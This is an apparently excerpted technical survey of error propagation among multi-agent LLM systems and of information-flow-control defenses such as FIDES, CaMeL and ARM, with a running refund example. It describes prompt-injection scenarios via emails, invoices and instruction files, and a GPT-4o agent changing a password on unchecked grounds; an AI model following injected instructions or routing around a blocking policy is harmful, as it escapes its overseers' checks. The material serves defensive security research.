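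On the ten worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol scored no better when its notes had to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open (1.57) than with ordinary notes (1.65). Such a list resembles the support status in a provenance record. Marking a conclusion as open doesn't give the next agent the observations it would need to settle the question. Longer notes did help, raising the score to 3.83 at 1,500 characters, probably because they had room for some of those observations.

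Liu recommends storing the full record outside the agents' working context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. This is close to Anthropic's advice, but neither Liu nor KC and Budathoki tested the exact arrangement. In their experiments, the log or record was already in the agent's context. An agent with only a reference has to decide to open the file, and may not do so if the summary seems complete.

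Which file the reference leads to also matters. In the refund example, the fourth agent would have seen the word "inferred" if it had followed a reference to the stored note, and would have seen how little evidence there was if it had followed one to the support thread. In the third agent's summary, it would have found only the same confident line again.

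## When several agents repeat the same claim

Suppose a parent agent asks three sub-agents which plan a customer in a refund case has, and all three answer "enterprise". Three matching reports can be much stronger evidence than one, but only if the sub-agents would make mistakes independently.

### What agreement adds

If a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a source that is right 80% of the time confirms it, the claim becomes 80% likely. The source would confirm a true claim with probability 0.8 and a false one with probability 0.2, so its confirmation multiplies the odds by 4, from 1:1 to 4:1.

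If two more sources of the same quality check the claim, and their mistakes are independent, each confirmation multiplies the odds by 4 again:

odds = 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1

The probability is 64/65, or 98.5%.

Suppose only one agent checked the claim and the other two repeat what it wrote. They would repeat it whether or not it was true, so their reports multiply the odds by 1, just as retrieving an old note does. The odds stay at 4 to 1 and the probability at 80%, and a hundred more copies wouldn't change them. An agent that mistook the copies for independent checks would expect to be wrong one time in 65, but would be wrong one time in five.

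Even occasional copying weakens the evidence that agreement provides. Suppose each of the other two agents has a 50% chance of copying the first and otherwise checks the claim itself. Each then agrees with the first agent with probability 0.9 if the claim is true (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and 0.6 if it is false (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). Each agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 4, so the final odds are 9 to 1, or a 90% probability that the claim is true.

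### The field that reveals copies

The evidence field is the only one of a provenance record's four parts that distinguishes these cases. Here are two sets of reports that the parent agent might receive about the customer.

| Source of the report "enterprise plan" | Evidence, first set | Evidence, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent A | Support thread | Support thread |
| Sub-agent B | Support thread | Row in the billing database |
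| Sub-agent C | Support thread | Signed contract |

The source field lists three different agents in both sets. The transmission history would show the copying if A had sent the claim to B and C, but not if all three had opened the same thread themselves. Three readings of a thread are still worth a little more than one, because B might catch something that A misread.

Software could count distinct pieces of evidence instead of agents, but it would have to trace each reference back to its origin. If A cites the thread, B cites the stored note and C cites the summary, the field lists three documents that all come from that thread. The shared origin is even harder to spot with the payment record from the refund example, because the record is in a company database but is based on the same guess.

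### Models that make the same mistakes

Agents can also make the same mistake without sharing any document. If two models both missed a question with three wrong options and chose among those at random, they would pick the same one a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantial agreement among models' wrong answers. When one pair of closely related Llama models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time.

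Models agreed more on wrong answers if they had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, so choosing strong models from different companies isn't enough to make their errors independent.

In the benchmark reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4%.

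If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time. The real vote was far less accurate. Still, the best single model is a demanding comparison, because a developer has to know in advance which model that is. A vote may be a reasonable choice for a developer who doesn't know.

Developers can measure the overlap before they rely on agreement. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer every question five times and pairs every answer from one model with every answer from the other. It then calculates

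shared failure = pairs in which both are wrong with the same answer / pairs in which at least one is wrong

Suppose two models each answer a question five times. The first gives the wrong answer B twice, and the second gives B twice and another wrong answer, C, once. Pairing each answer from the first model with each from the second makes 25 pairs. The measure excludes the six pairs in which both answers are right. Four of the remaining 19 match on B, so the result is 4/19, or 0.21. The measure needs an answer key, so it suits a test set better than a live pipeline.

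### How much weight models give to other models' answers

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) tested whether models give more weight to human experts than to other language models. They asked four models yes-or-no questions and added a line such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO". They attributed the answers to experts, friends or other LLMs, and varied the group size from one to nine. The group was right on about half the questions, so its answer carried no information on average, though the models could not detect this.

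The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when a unanimous group of nine supported it. The first column gives the range of the four models' error rates without a group.

| Questions | Wrong with no group | Wrong with nine other LLMs | Wrong with nine experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 10–12% | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 4–11% | 15.5% | 39.0% |
| Moral judgement | 13–38% | 38.7% | 63.9% |

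The last two columns, which Bajaj and Tiganj call harmful conformity, include wrong answers the model would have given on its own. Allowing for these, nine other LLMs changed the model's answer on only about 5% of reading comprehension questions, while nine experts changed it on about 25%. Friends had about as much influence as other LLMs.

The label on the group mattered more than its size. In Bajaj and Tiganj's regression, calling the group experts instead of other LLMs multiplied the odds of following it by about 2.7. Increasing its size from one to nine multiplied them by only about 1.4, if the regression used natural logarithms. (It also included interaction terms, so both figures are rough.)

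On reading comprehension, nine other LLMs shifted Llama 3.3 70B's log-odds by 3.70 towards a wrong answer, and nine experts shifted them by 7.97. A single independent source that is right 80% of the time should shift them by log 4, or 1.39. Llama therefore gave nine LLMs about as much weight as two or three such sources, and nine experts as much as nearly six.

Models often share mistakes, so counting nine of them as two or three sources isn't obviously too generous. But the prompts never varied whether the respondents had worked separately, so the experiment can't show whether models give less weight to copied claims. A simple extension would be to tell the model in some prompts that all nine respondents had read the same web page, and in others that each had read a different one.

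In a second experiment, the models received opposite answers from one person and one LLM. Most of the time, they kept the answer they had given without advice. When they changed it and the person was an expert, they moved towards the person rather than the LLM in 81% to 95% of cases, depending on the type of question. When the person was a friend, they did so in only 28% to 40%.

This preference for experts may not extend to every choice between people and machines. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms but mostly chose the algorithm when they had to bet on one of the two. They significantly favoured the algorithm in 35 of 48 combinations of model and task, and the human in three. The study used older models, such as GPT-3.5, and an algorithm isn't necessarily a language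 model, so the studies don't directly contradict each other. They suggest that asking a model whom it trusts is a poor way to predict what it will do.

### A model of repeated exposure

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, used a contagion model to describe how a claim spreads through a group of agents. Each agent is a point in a graph, and an arrow from one agent to another means the second reads what the first writes. An agent has adopted a claim if it asserts it or relies on it.

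The model has two parameters. The adoption probability, *β*, is the chance that one neighbour that has adopted the claim leads an agent to adopt it in the next round. The recovery rate, *δ*, is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a round, whether because it forgets, corrects itself or checks. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the probabilities that an agent's neighbours have adopted the claim, the probability that at least one of them passes it on is

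*f* = 1 − (1 − *βs*₁)(1 − *βs*₂)…

The agent's own probability *s* then changes to

new *s* = (1 − *δ*) × *s* + (1 − *s*) × *f*

The first term covers an agent that already held the claim and keeps it, and the second covers one that newly adopts it. Suppose *β* is 0.37 and an agent that hasn't adopted the claim has three neighbours that have. Each neighbour fails to pass it on with probability 0.63, and all three fail with probability 0.63³, or 0.25. The agent therefore adopts the claim with probability 0.75, compared with 0.37 if it had only one such neighbour.

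The calculation is the same whether the neighbours checked the claim separately or copied it from one message. If agents behave this way, repeating a claim can double the chance that an agent adopts it, even when the repetition adds no evidence.

Xie and colleagues estimated the parameters by running five agents for five rounds in each of four layouts, with 20 trials per layout. The table shows the fitted values and the share of agents that had adopted the message by the end.

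| Layout | Adoption probability | Recovery rate | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star (a central agent exchanges messages with the others) | 0.670 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.920 | 0.005 | 92.0% |
| Chain with some links back | 0.850 | 0.020 | 82.3% |
| Mesh (every agent reads every other) | 0.370 | 0.025 | 98.2% |

The agents in these trials spread a random codeword with no meaning, and the researchers counted an agent as having adopted it if its output contained the exact string. The fitted values therefore describe copying rather than belief. The near-zero recovery rates don't show that agents almost never correct a mistake, because there was no mistake to correct. The researchers also treated a trial as fully adopted for all remaining rounds once every agent had the codeword, which hides any later recovery.

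The curves fit closely, but that is weak evidence for the model because each fit used two adjustable parameters to match four points. When the researchers fitted the model to runs with actual false claims, the average squared error was 0.029, or a typical miss of about 17 percentage points, compared with 3 to 7 points for the codeword.

Bajaj and Tiganj's results also suggest that false claims spread less readily than codewords. With an adoption probability of 0.37 per neighbour, nine neighbours would persuade an agent 98% of the time. The models in their study gave the wrong answer in only 16% to 39% of cases when nine other LLMs supported it. A model that knows something about a question has a reason to resist the group, which it doesn't have with a codeword.

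### The growth criterion and the one-way chain

Xie and colleagues also derive a test for whether a claim will spread from a small start. When few agents have adopted the claim, the equations simplify, and growth depends on the layout's spectral radius, *ρ*. A table of who reads whom forms a matrix, and its spectral radius is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. Roughly, it measures how fast the number of routes through the graph multiplies as messages go round. The claim should grow if

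*β* × *ρ* > *δ*

In a one-way chain, no message returns to an agent that has already handled it. After enough steps no routes remain, so the spectral radius is zero. The left side of the test is then zero for any adoption probability, so the test never predicts growth.

Xie and colleagues' "layered" layout is such a chain. The appendix defines it as five agents in a row, each linked only to the next. Its fitted adoption probability was the highest of the four layouts, and 92% of the agents ended up with the codeword, so the test fails on one of the paper's own layouts.

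The spectral radius is 2 for the star and 4 for the mesh, so the left side is 1.34 and 1.48, far above the recovery rate, and the test correctly predicts growth. The prediction for the chain with links back is less certain because the researchers added each of the four possible return links with a probability of 30%. One such link raises the spectral radius to 1, but there was a 24% chance that none were added, which would have left a plain chain.

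The test fails because a spectral radius describes growth over many rounds, while a chain produces its answer in only a few steps. A claim in a one-way chain can't keep reinforcing itself, and in the model it would eventually die out if agents sometimes dropped it. But after one step in the fitted chain, the expected number of agents with the codeword rises from 1 to 1.9, and after four steps the claim can already be in the final report.

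Xie and colleagues describe the test as a heuristic rather than a calibrated predictor of risk. For a pipeline without loops, a developer would do better to estimate the chance that a claim reaches the last agent.

### Results in six frameworks

The researchers next followed a false claim, an outdated notice about where some data was stored, through groups of three or four agents built with six frameworks. The agents were connected in chains in MetaGPT and LangChain, in stars in LangGraph and CrewAI, and in meshes in AutoGen and CAMEL.

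In five of the six, every agent had adopted the notice by the end, and in LangChain 89.2% had. Some groups included an agent assigned to review the others' work, but the notice still spread. The first agent had no reason to doubt the notice, and the reviewers apparently had nothing to check it against. The experiment therefore shows how far a claim spreads once an agent accepts it, but not how readily agents accept false claims in the first place.

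In the two star layouts, the claim reached all the agents when it started with the central one. When it started with a worker, it reached an average of 15.9% of them in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. The central agent can evidently act as a filter, so it is a good place to put a check.

Xie and colleagues also argue that groups become harder to correct over time, which they call consensus inertia. A correction at the second step came after an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, and one at the sixth step came after 3.9. But later corrections always follow more contaminated work, and the measure doesn't show how hard a correction was or whether it succeeded.

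### Tracking where each claim came from

Their remedy is a layer of software that reads every message before the next agent does. It splits the message into single claims and compares each one with a lineage graph, a record of earlier claims with their sources, their times and which other claims they support or contradict. It then sorts the claims into three groups:

- Claims that follow from confirmed ones go through.
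- Claims that contradict confirmed ones go back to the agent that wrote them, with the conflicting evidence.
- The rest count as uncertain, and the layer's setting determines what happens to them.

The Speed setting uses the least computation and lets uncertain claims through with a tag. Balanced checks uncertain claims from influential agents, such as one that summarises others' work, and Strict checks all uncertain claims. The checks use a knowledge base and a language model, GPT-4o-mini.

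In this design, a claim becomes confirmed only if it follows from other confirmed claims or passes a check, so the enterprise plan claim would stay uncertain even if ten agents repeated it. In the refund example, Speed would pass the claim on with a tag, while Balanced would probably check it when the third agent summarised the case. The check would help only if the layer had access to the billing database.

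Xie and colleagues tested the layer on three of the frameworks, one for each layout. The table shows how often the final result was free of the false claim, how often it was also usable, and the average cost per result that was both.

| Method | Free of the false claim | Also usable | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Software screens whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
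| Lineage layer, Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Lineage layer, Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Lineage layer, Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

The paper's headline claim that the layer prevents the error from reaching the final result in "at least 89% of runs" refers to the lowest of these three averages, so individual tests can have lower rates. In one LangGraph test, Speed kept the error out of only 58.3% of results. The averages also include three ways of presenting the claim, one of which rarely succeeded even without the layer. Excluding that one lowers the average for Speed to about 86%.

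Strict used 2.7 times as many tokens as Speed for a gain of five percentage points. Both were slower than having agents review their own messages but produced far more usable results.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from blocking claims. When the layer could sort and check claims but not block them or send them back, only 3.1% of results were free of the false claim, compared with 2.2% with no layer. This fits the earlier evidence that models often repeat claims marked "unchecked".

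The layer can also make mistakes. When its small model classified a claim as following from confirmed ones, it was wrong a fifth of the time. It rarely classified claims this way, which limits the damage, but a false claim that gets through becomes confirmed and can then be used to confirm others.

### What the factors 17.2 and 4.4 measure

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the Kim and colleagues who surveyed attacks on agents) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. It found that agents that worked separately and combined their results at the end multiplied errors by a factor of 17.2, while teams with a central coordinator multiplied them by 4.4. Both figures often appear in arguments about whether groups of agents multiply errors.

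In the Google Research post *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, Kim and Liu (2026) described the factor as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. On that reading, separate agents would produce 17 times as many wrong results as a single agent. This is impossible because single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, and even a team that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as often.

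The current version of the paper calls the figures "trace-level" factors. The researchers estimated them from tokens in execution traces, which are logs of what agents wrote and did during a task. The factors therefore describe extra work associated with errors during a run, not errors in final answers. They don't measure total work either, since the separate agents took only 58% more turns than a single agent.

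For task errors, the paper defines a different factor, which is a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's. The last column below shows this factor, calculated from the average success rates.

| Type of team | Trace-level factor | Average success | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Separate agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate with each other | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
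| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Coordinator plus some direct contact | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

Separate agents failed only 18% more often than a single agent, and the other teams failed about as often as a single agent. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, the trace-level factor had no significant effect on success by itself (*p* = 0.658). The paper also reports that factual errors fell by 22.7% on average when agents checked each other's work or had a coordinator to do so, and rose by 4.6% when they worked separately. A coordinator with a trace-level factor of 4.4 can therefore still reduce factual errors.

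The misreading is easy to make because the paper's own introduction still says that individual mistakes "cascade to the final output". Kim and Liu's post covers an earlier stage of the work, with 180 configurations, and doesn't distinguish the two kinds of factor.

### When several agents did better than one

Results differ widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The table compares a single agent with the best and worst type of team on each of the study's six benchmarks. Changes are relative to the single agent's score.

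| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (+80.8%), coordinator | +57%, separate |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (+9.2%), debate | −35%, separate |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (+5.6%), debate | −11%, separate |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (+1.7%), separate | −19.2%, coordinator |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% (−2.1%), coordinator plus direct contact | −14.9%, separate |
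| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (−39.1%), coordinator plus direct contact | −70.0%, separate |

Teams did best on financial analysis, where the work divides naturally. In one example, one agent read regulatory news, another read company filings, a third assessed the effect on operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. Several reports are worth more than one when each contributes evidence the others don't have, as these did, instead of repeating a claim.

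The Minecraft tasks are hard to split between agents because each crafting step changes the materials available for the next. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three turns. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, though any of them could have checked the inventory immediately, and it used up its budget on messages. All the systems had the same total token budget, so discussion left fewer tokens for the task.

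Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The table partly supports this, but debating agents still helped a little on office tasks, where a single agent scored 62.9%, and teams barely helped on command-line tasks, even though a single agent scored low there.

The statistical support is also weaker than the paper suggests. After the researchers allowed for having only six benchmarks, the result that held up was that systems do better on tasks where a single agent does better, which is only weak evidence about teams. The terms they downgraded to "directional" patterns included the one that tests whether a high starting score reduces the benefit of adding agents.

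Adding a weaker model to a team may make the team's errors more independent, but the weaker model also makes more errors. In a preliminary test of 13 mixed teams on web research, those with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2.0 points higher, which Kim and colleagues attribute largely to the stronger model in each.

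## Integrity labels enforced by software outside the model

Xie and colleagues' lineage layer worked mainly by blocking claims, whereas information-flow control blocks actions. Software labels each piece of data, works out which labels a proposed action depends on, and refuses to carry out the action if those labels break a rule. An attacker gains nothing by persuading the model to ignore the rule, because the model plays no part in applying it. Dorothy Denning published a mathematical version of this method in 1976, long before language models.

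### Labels and the rule for combining them

The simplest system of integrity labels has two, trusted and untrusted. "Untrusted" means that someone outside a trusted group could have written or altered the data, whether or not anyone did. The labels have an order, with trusted below untrusted, and combined data takes the higher label. Using ⊔ for combination:

trusted ⊔ trusted = trusted

trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

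untrusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

If an agent takes an amount from its company's ledger and an account number from a web page, the resulting payment request is untrusted, and it stays untrusted even if the agent adds more data from the ledger.

Confidentiality labels work the same way, with public below secret. A label can also be a set of people. If Ann, Bob and Cy may read one document, and Bob, Cy and Dee may read another, only Bob and Cy may read a text that draws on both. For integrity, the set contains everyone who could have written the data, so the set for a text that draws on two documents includes everyone in either document's set.

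A policy then states which labels each action accepts. It might let an agent summarise any data, but allow a consequential action such as a payment only if all the data that influenced it is trusted.

### How FIDES tracks what an agent has read

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply these rules to agents in a system called FIDES. Its planner, the software that decides whether to run the model, call a tool or reply to the user, keeps one label for the whole conversation. In the basic version, every new message updates it:

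new label = old label ⊔ label of the message

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise their three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague.

1. The system message and the user's request are trusted, so the conversation starts as trusted.
2. The model asks to read the emails. It has read only trusted text, so its request is trusted and the software runs the tool.
3. The emails are untrusted, because strangers can write to the user. Adding them makes the conversation untrusted.
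4. The model writes a summary and asks to send it. This request is untrusted, and the policy blocks it.

The request in step 4 inherits the label of everything the model has read because the software can't determine which parts influenced it. In an ordinary program, the software can trace which variables a sum used, but in a language model, a sentence in one email could change the summary, the recipient or the decision to send anything, without any of its words appearing in the request. FIDES therefore treats every message as having influenced the output. This is safe, but it blocks the summary even when all three emails are harmless.

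### Hiding data from the planner

FIDES reduces the problem by keeping some data out of the main model's context. When a tool returns something that would raise the conversation's label, the software stores it in a variable and shows the model only a name, such as #read_emails_0. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the software fills in the contents. The conversation stays trusted because the model hasn't read the emails.

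To summarise the emails, FIDES calls a second, quarantined model that has no tools, and stores its answer in another variable. The main model then issues a call to send that variable to the colleague. The decision to send and the choice of recipient are now trusted, but the text of the message is not. A policy can allow that combination, since the emails can affect what the message contains but not where it goes. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious email could still make the summary wrong.

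Hiding text is harder when the next step depends on it. If the user wants a calendar entry only when an email proposes a meeting, the main model has to learn whether one does. FIDES can have the quarantined model answer yes or no, then show the main model only that answer. The label marks the answer as untrusted and limited to one bit of information. A policy may accept it for a consequential action, since one bit is too little to hold a planted instruction.

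### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

The main test used GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings. The table shows the number of successful attacks after the researchers removed cases the benchmark had misjudged. The other columns show the share of tasks completed in each setting when there was no attack, with the simple average of the four in the last column.

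| Planner | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

The checks stopped every attack, with or without hidden variables. But Costa and colleagues had labelled a field untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so the result shows that enforcement works when the labels are right. A company would have to choose its labels without knowing which fields future attacks will use.

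The paper reports that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner, meaning its completion rate is eight points higher when both use checks. With checks, FIDES's completion rate was 34 points lower than an unprotected agent's. Much of that loss came from GPT-4o's difficulty in using variables, since FIDES was already 24 points behind without checks. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, handled variables much better. With o1, FIDES was only 6.3 points behind the basic planner without checks, and its lead with checks grew to 16 points.

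Many of the failures in banking happened because the policy worked as intended. In some tasks, the user told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as to schedule a payment. Reading the file made the conversation untrusted, so the software blocked the payment. The user had given the file some authority, as with the installation guide discussed earlier, but the policy didn't account for that.

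### CaMeL and plans made in advance

CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), separates control from data more strictly. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes CaMeL as having a privileged model that translates the user's request into code and a quarantined model that extracts values from untrusted material but can't change the code. If the code is written to find an invoice, extract the account number and pay, nothing in the invoice can add another step.

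The invoice can still contain the wrong account number. CaMeL therefore attaches "capabilities" to each value, which record where the value came from and who may receive it. Each tool has its own policy based on these records. For example, a payment tool could require an account number from the company's list of suppliers and reject one from an email.

FIDES lets the model plan one step at a time, using whatever it has been able to read, and applies a general rule to the labels. CaMeL's main model never sees the values that its code produces, so they can't influence the plan. CaMeL's policies can be more specific than a comparison of two labels, but the protection depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for every tool.

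Girrens and Wang's own system, SPA, shows how much strict checks can reduce task completion when the plan is written first. It writes the complete plan for a request, checks the labels throughout, and stops if any check fails. No attack succeeded on AgentDojo, but turning on the label checks cut task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. On a version in which later requests reuse stored results, 0.2% of attacks succeeded and completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. Most of the loss came from plans that used an untrusted tool result in a more sensitive action, which many legitimate tasks require. CaMeL's tool-specific policies could reduce completion by more or less than this, depending on how its developers write them.

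### Why labels become too broad

Under the combination rule, a conversation that becomes untrusted stays untrusted. Suppose each tool result that the model reads has a 5% chance of being untrusted, independently of the others. The probability that the conversation is still trusted is 0.95^20, or about 36%, after 20 results and about 8% after 50. After the first untrusted result, the policy blocks every consequential action, even those unrelated to that result.

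When a system has many labels, almost every piece of data ends up carrying all of them, so the labels no longer distinguish one piece of data from another. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, calls this label explosion. Other researchers call the gradual version label creep.

Labels also spread between agents. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, without running any language models. Certain tools introduced a sensitive label, and every agent that handled labelled material kept the label from then on. The researchers measured the share of tool calls that introduced the label or ran under it, and compared each layout of agents with an ideal one that had exactly the direct links the task needed.

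With five agents, 20 tool calls and four sensitive tools, the share was about five percentage points above the ideal in a star, four in a hierarchy and three in a ring, and it matched the ideal in a mesh. Claims spread quickly in Xie and colleagues' mesh, but the agents there read everything the others wrote, whereas these agents passed on only what the next tool call needed. In a star, that material goes through the central agent, which picks up a label from data it doesn't use.

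Using more agents lowered the share further, because each one handled less, but it also added links to monitor. The number of links in a mesh rises from 10 with five agents to 190 with 20. Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. No arrangement removed the problem, because even the ideal layout has to pass labelled results to the steps that need them. The simulated labels concerned confidentiality, but integrity labels combine in the same way.

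A parent agent can also avoid taking on a sub-agent's label by not reading its report. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), the sub-agent's output comes back sealed and labelled, and the parent's own label rises only if the parent opens the output. Unlike the quarantined model in FIDES, the sub-agent can use tools, and its own label limits what it may do after it reads untrusted data. This suits a parent that only has to forward the report, since basing a decision on the report requires opening it.

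*Sightline* (2026) takes a more ambitious approach. It estimates which inputs the model actually used for each tool call and drops the labels from the rest. On an agent running Qwen3-8B, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels but dropped a label it should have kept in 3.9% of episodes. No attack in the test got past the integrity policy, but because of these misses, the method can't give the same guarantee as the cautious rule.

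*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also discusses endorsement, in which an authorised party declares that certain untrusted data may count as trusted for a specific purpose. For example, a user could endorse the file of banking instructions. Each endorsement is an exception to the policy, so someone has to decide who may grant one and how far it extends.

### Tracing influence through meaning

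*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's log after a run has finished. NeuroTaint tries to establish whether untrusted data actually influenced an action, whereas FIDES checks whether it could have.

It first builds a graph of what the agent read, stored, retrieved and did, and keeps it across sessions. For each sensitive action, it then looks for traces of the untrusted sources connected to that action. It checks for a unique marker it added to the source, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning. For long documents, it repeats the comparison on smaller pieces.

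An untrusted page can also change what an agent does without leaving any content behind. If the comparisons find nothing, NeuroTaint gives a language model the agent's history, with the source replaced by neutral text, and prompts it to judge whether the agent would still have taken the action. The result is only that model's judgment, and the confidence it reports isn't a calibrated probability.

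The table compares NeuroTaint with FIDES, which the researchers used as a detector. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that were correct, with recall, the share of real cases found. A perfect score is 1.

| Benchmark | What counts as a case | FIDES, F1 | NeuroTaint, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaintBench | Untrusted source influenced the action | 0.522 | 0.928 |
| InjecAgent, base | Unsafe action | 0.993 | 0.994 |
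| InjecAgent, enhanced | Unsafe action | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| ToolEmu, selected cases | Unsafe action | 0.760 | 0.760 |

The large gap appears only on TaintBench, which Cai and colleagues built themselves around the kinds of influence that NeuroTaint looks for. It has 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, and half of the scenarios contain real influence. FIDES raised 106 false alarms because it treats any path from an untrusted source to a sensitive action as a possible influence. That caution is deliberate, since FIDES has to stop an attack before it happens.

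FIDES also raised no alarms in four of the frameworks, missing all 40 real cases there. This may be due more to how the researchers connected it to those frameworks than to any weakness in the labels. Without those four, its F1 would be about 0.58, still far below NeuroTaint's overall score. NeuroTaint seems much better at the narrower task of identifying which source affected which action.

The method missed 13 real cases, mostly ones where the content had been paraphrased repeatedly or kept in memory for a long time, so it is least reliable for claims that several agents have reworded. Most of its 16 false alarms came from outputs that shared a topic with the source or that the model could have written from general knowledge. The method also works too late to stop a refund, though it could help an investigator find the support thread behind one.

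### Separate labels for separate fields

Labels can also cover only part of a record. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes ARM, a system that sits between an agent and its tools and gives data one of five trust levels. From lowest to highest, these are tool descriptions, untrusted tool output, trusted tool output, user input and system instructions. Data derived from several sources gets the lowest of their levels.

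In one of Chinaei's examples, a contact record contains a name that the organisation trusts and an email address that an outsider supplied. ARM lets the agent use the name in a sensitive call but blocks the address. With a single label for the whole record, ARM would have to allow both or block both. FIDES can also label individual fields, and in its evaluation it used these labels to hide fields of emails.

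ARM also records the calls it blocks. The agent learns something from a refusal, such as that a file exists, so ARM treats the next tool call as influenced by the refusal and blocks it too. This can block a harmless call, and can miss the refusal's influence on later calls.

Chinaei tested ARM on three hand-built scenarios, one for each main feature. ARM blocked the harmful action in all three, while a simple check of whether a value had appeared earlier in the session blocked none. Each decision took less than a millisecond. The tests don't show how often ARM would block legitimate work, and they cover only single agents.

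Field labels would suit the payment record at the end of the refund example, where the date and amount come from the payment system but the reason comes from an agent's guess. In ARM, however, a field has the same level as the whole record unless a developer sets a different one, so the developer would have to know in advance that the "reason" field deserves less trust.

### The enterprise plan in FIDES

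Suppose the refund agents run on FIDES, with a policy that allows a refund only if everything that influenced the decision is trusted. Whether the refund goes out then depends on who could write in the support thread and whether the integrity label survives between sessions, both of which have little to do with the customer's plan.

According to *MemLineage* (2026), FIDES keeps labels only for the length of a run. The paper proposes storing them with each memory entry under a cryptographic signature, so that software can detect any attempt to change a label. The table gives the claim's label at each step if the agents read everything openly.

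| Step | Customer wrote in the thread, labels stored with notes | Customer wrote in the thread, labels lost after the run | Only staff wrote in the thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First agent reads the thread and saves a note | Untrusted | Untrusted | Trusted |
| 2. Second agent retrieves the note | Untrusted | Trusted, as company data | Trusted |
| 3. Third agent summarises the case | Untrusted | Trusted | Trusted |
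| 4. Fourth agent requests the refund | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |

The evidence for the claim is the same in all three columns. In the first column, the software blocks the refund because the customer could have influenced the note. That is a good reason to be careful, but the software would also block the refund if the first agent had read the thread perfectly and the customer really was on the enterprise plan.

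The fourth agent could get a better result by keeping the summary in a hidden variable and looking up the customer in the billing database. The conversation would then stay trusted, and the agent could decide based on the billing row. FIDES doesn't instruct agents to do this, but it notifies the model when it blocks a call, which gives a capable model a reason to look for another way.

The yes-or-no feature could undo that benefit. A quarantined model could read the summary and answer "yes" when asked whether the customer is on the enterprise plan. One bit can't contain an attacker's instructions, but it can pass on this mistake, and if the policy accepts one untrusted bit, the refund goes out.

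### Trusted inputs and false conclusions

The third column shows the main limit of integrity labels. A model that reads only trusted text produces output labelled trusted, however badly it reasons, because the combination rule accounts for the inputs but not the quality of the inference. Costa and colleagues acknowledge in their threat model that models make mistakes even when all the data is trusted.

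In a banking task from their results, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The amounts and dates were trusted, but one transaction's description was untrusted and hidden in a variable. GPT-4o decided that a large amount looked suspicious and changed the password without opening the description, which might have explained the transaction. The conversation was still trusted, so the policy allowed the change, and the benchmark scored the task as completed.

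Under ARM's rule, as Chinaei defines it, a tool call with no recorded source data gets the highest trust level, the same as system instructions. If a model invented a plan name and put it in a tool call, this part of ARM would not block the call, because no low-trust source had contributed to it.

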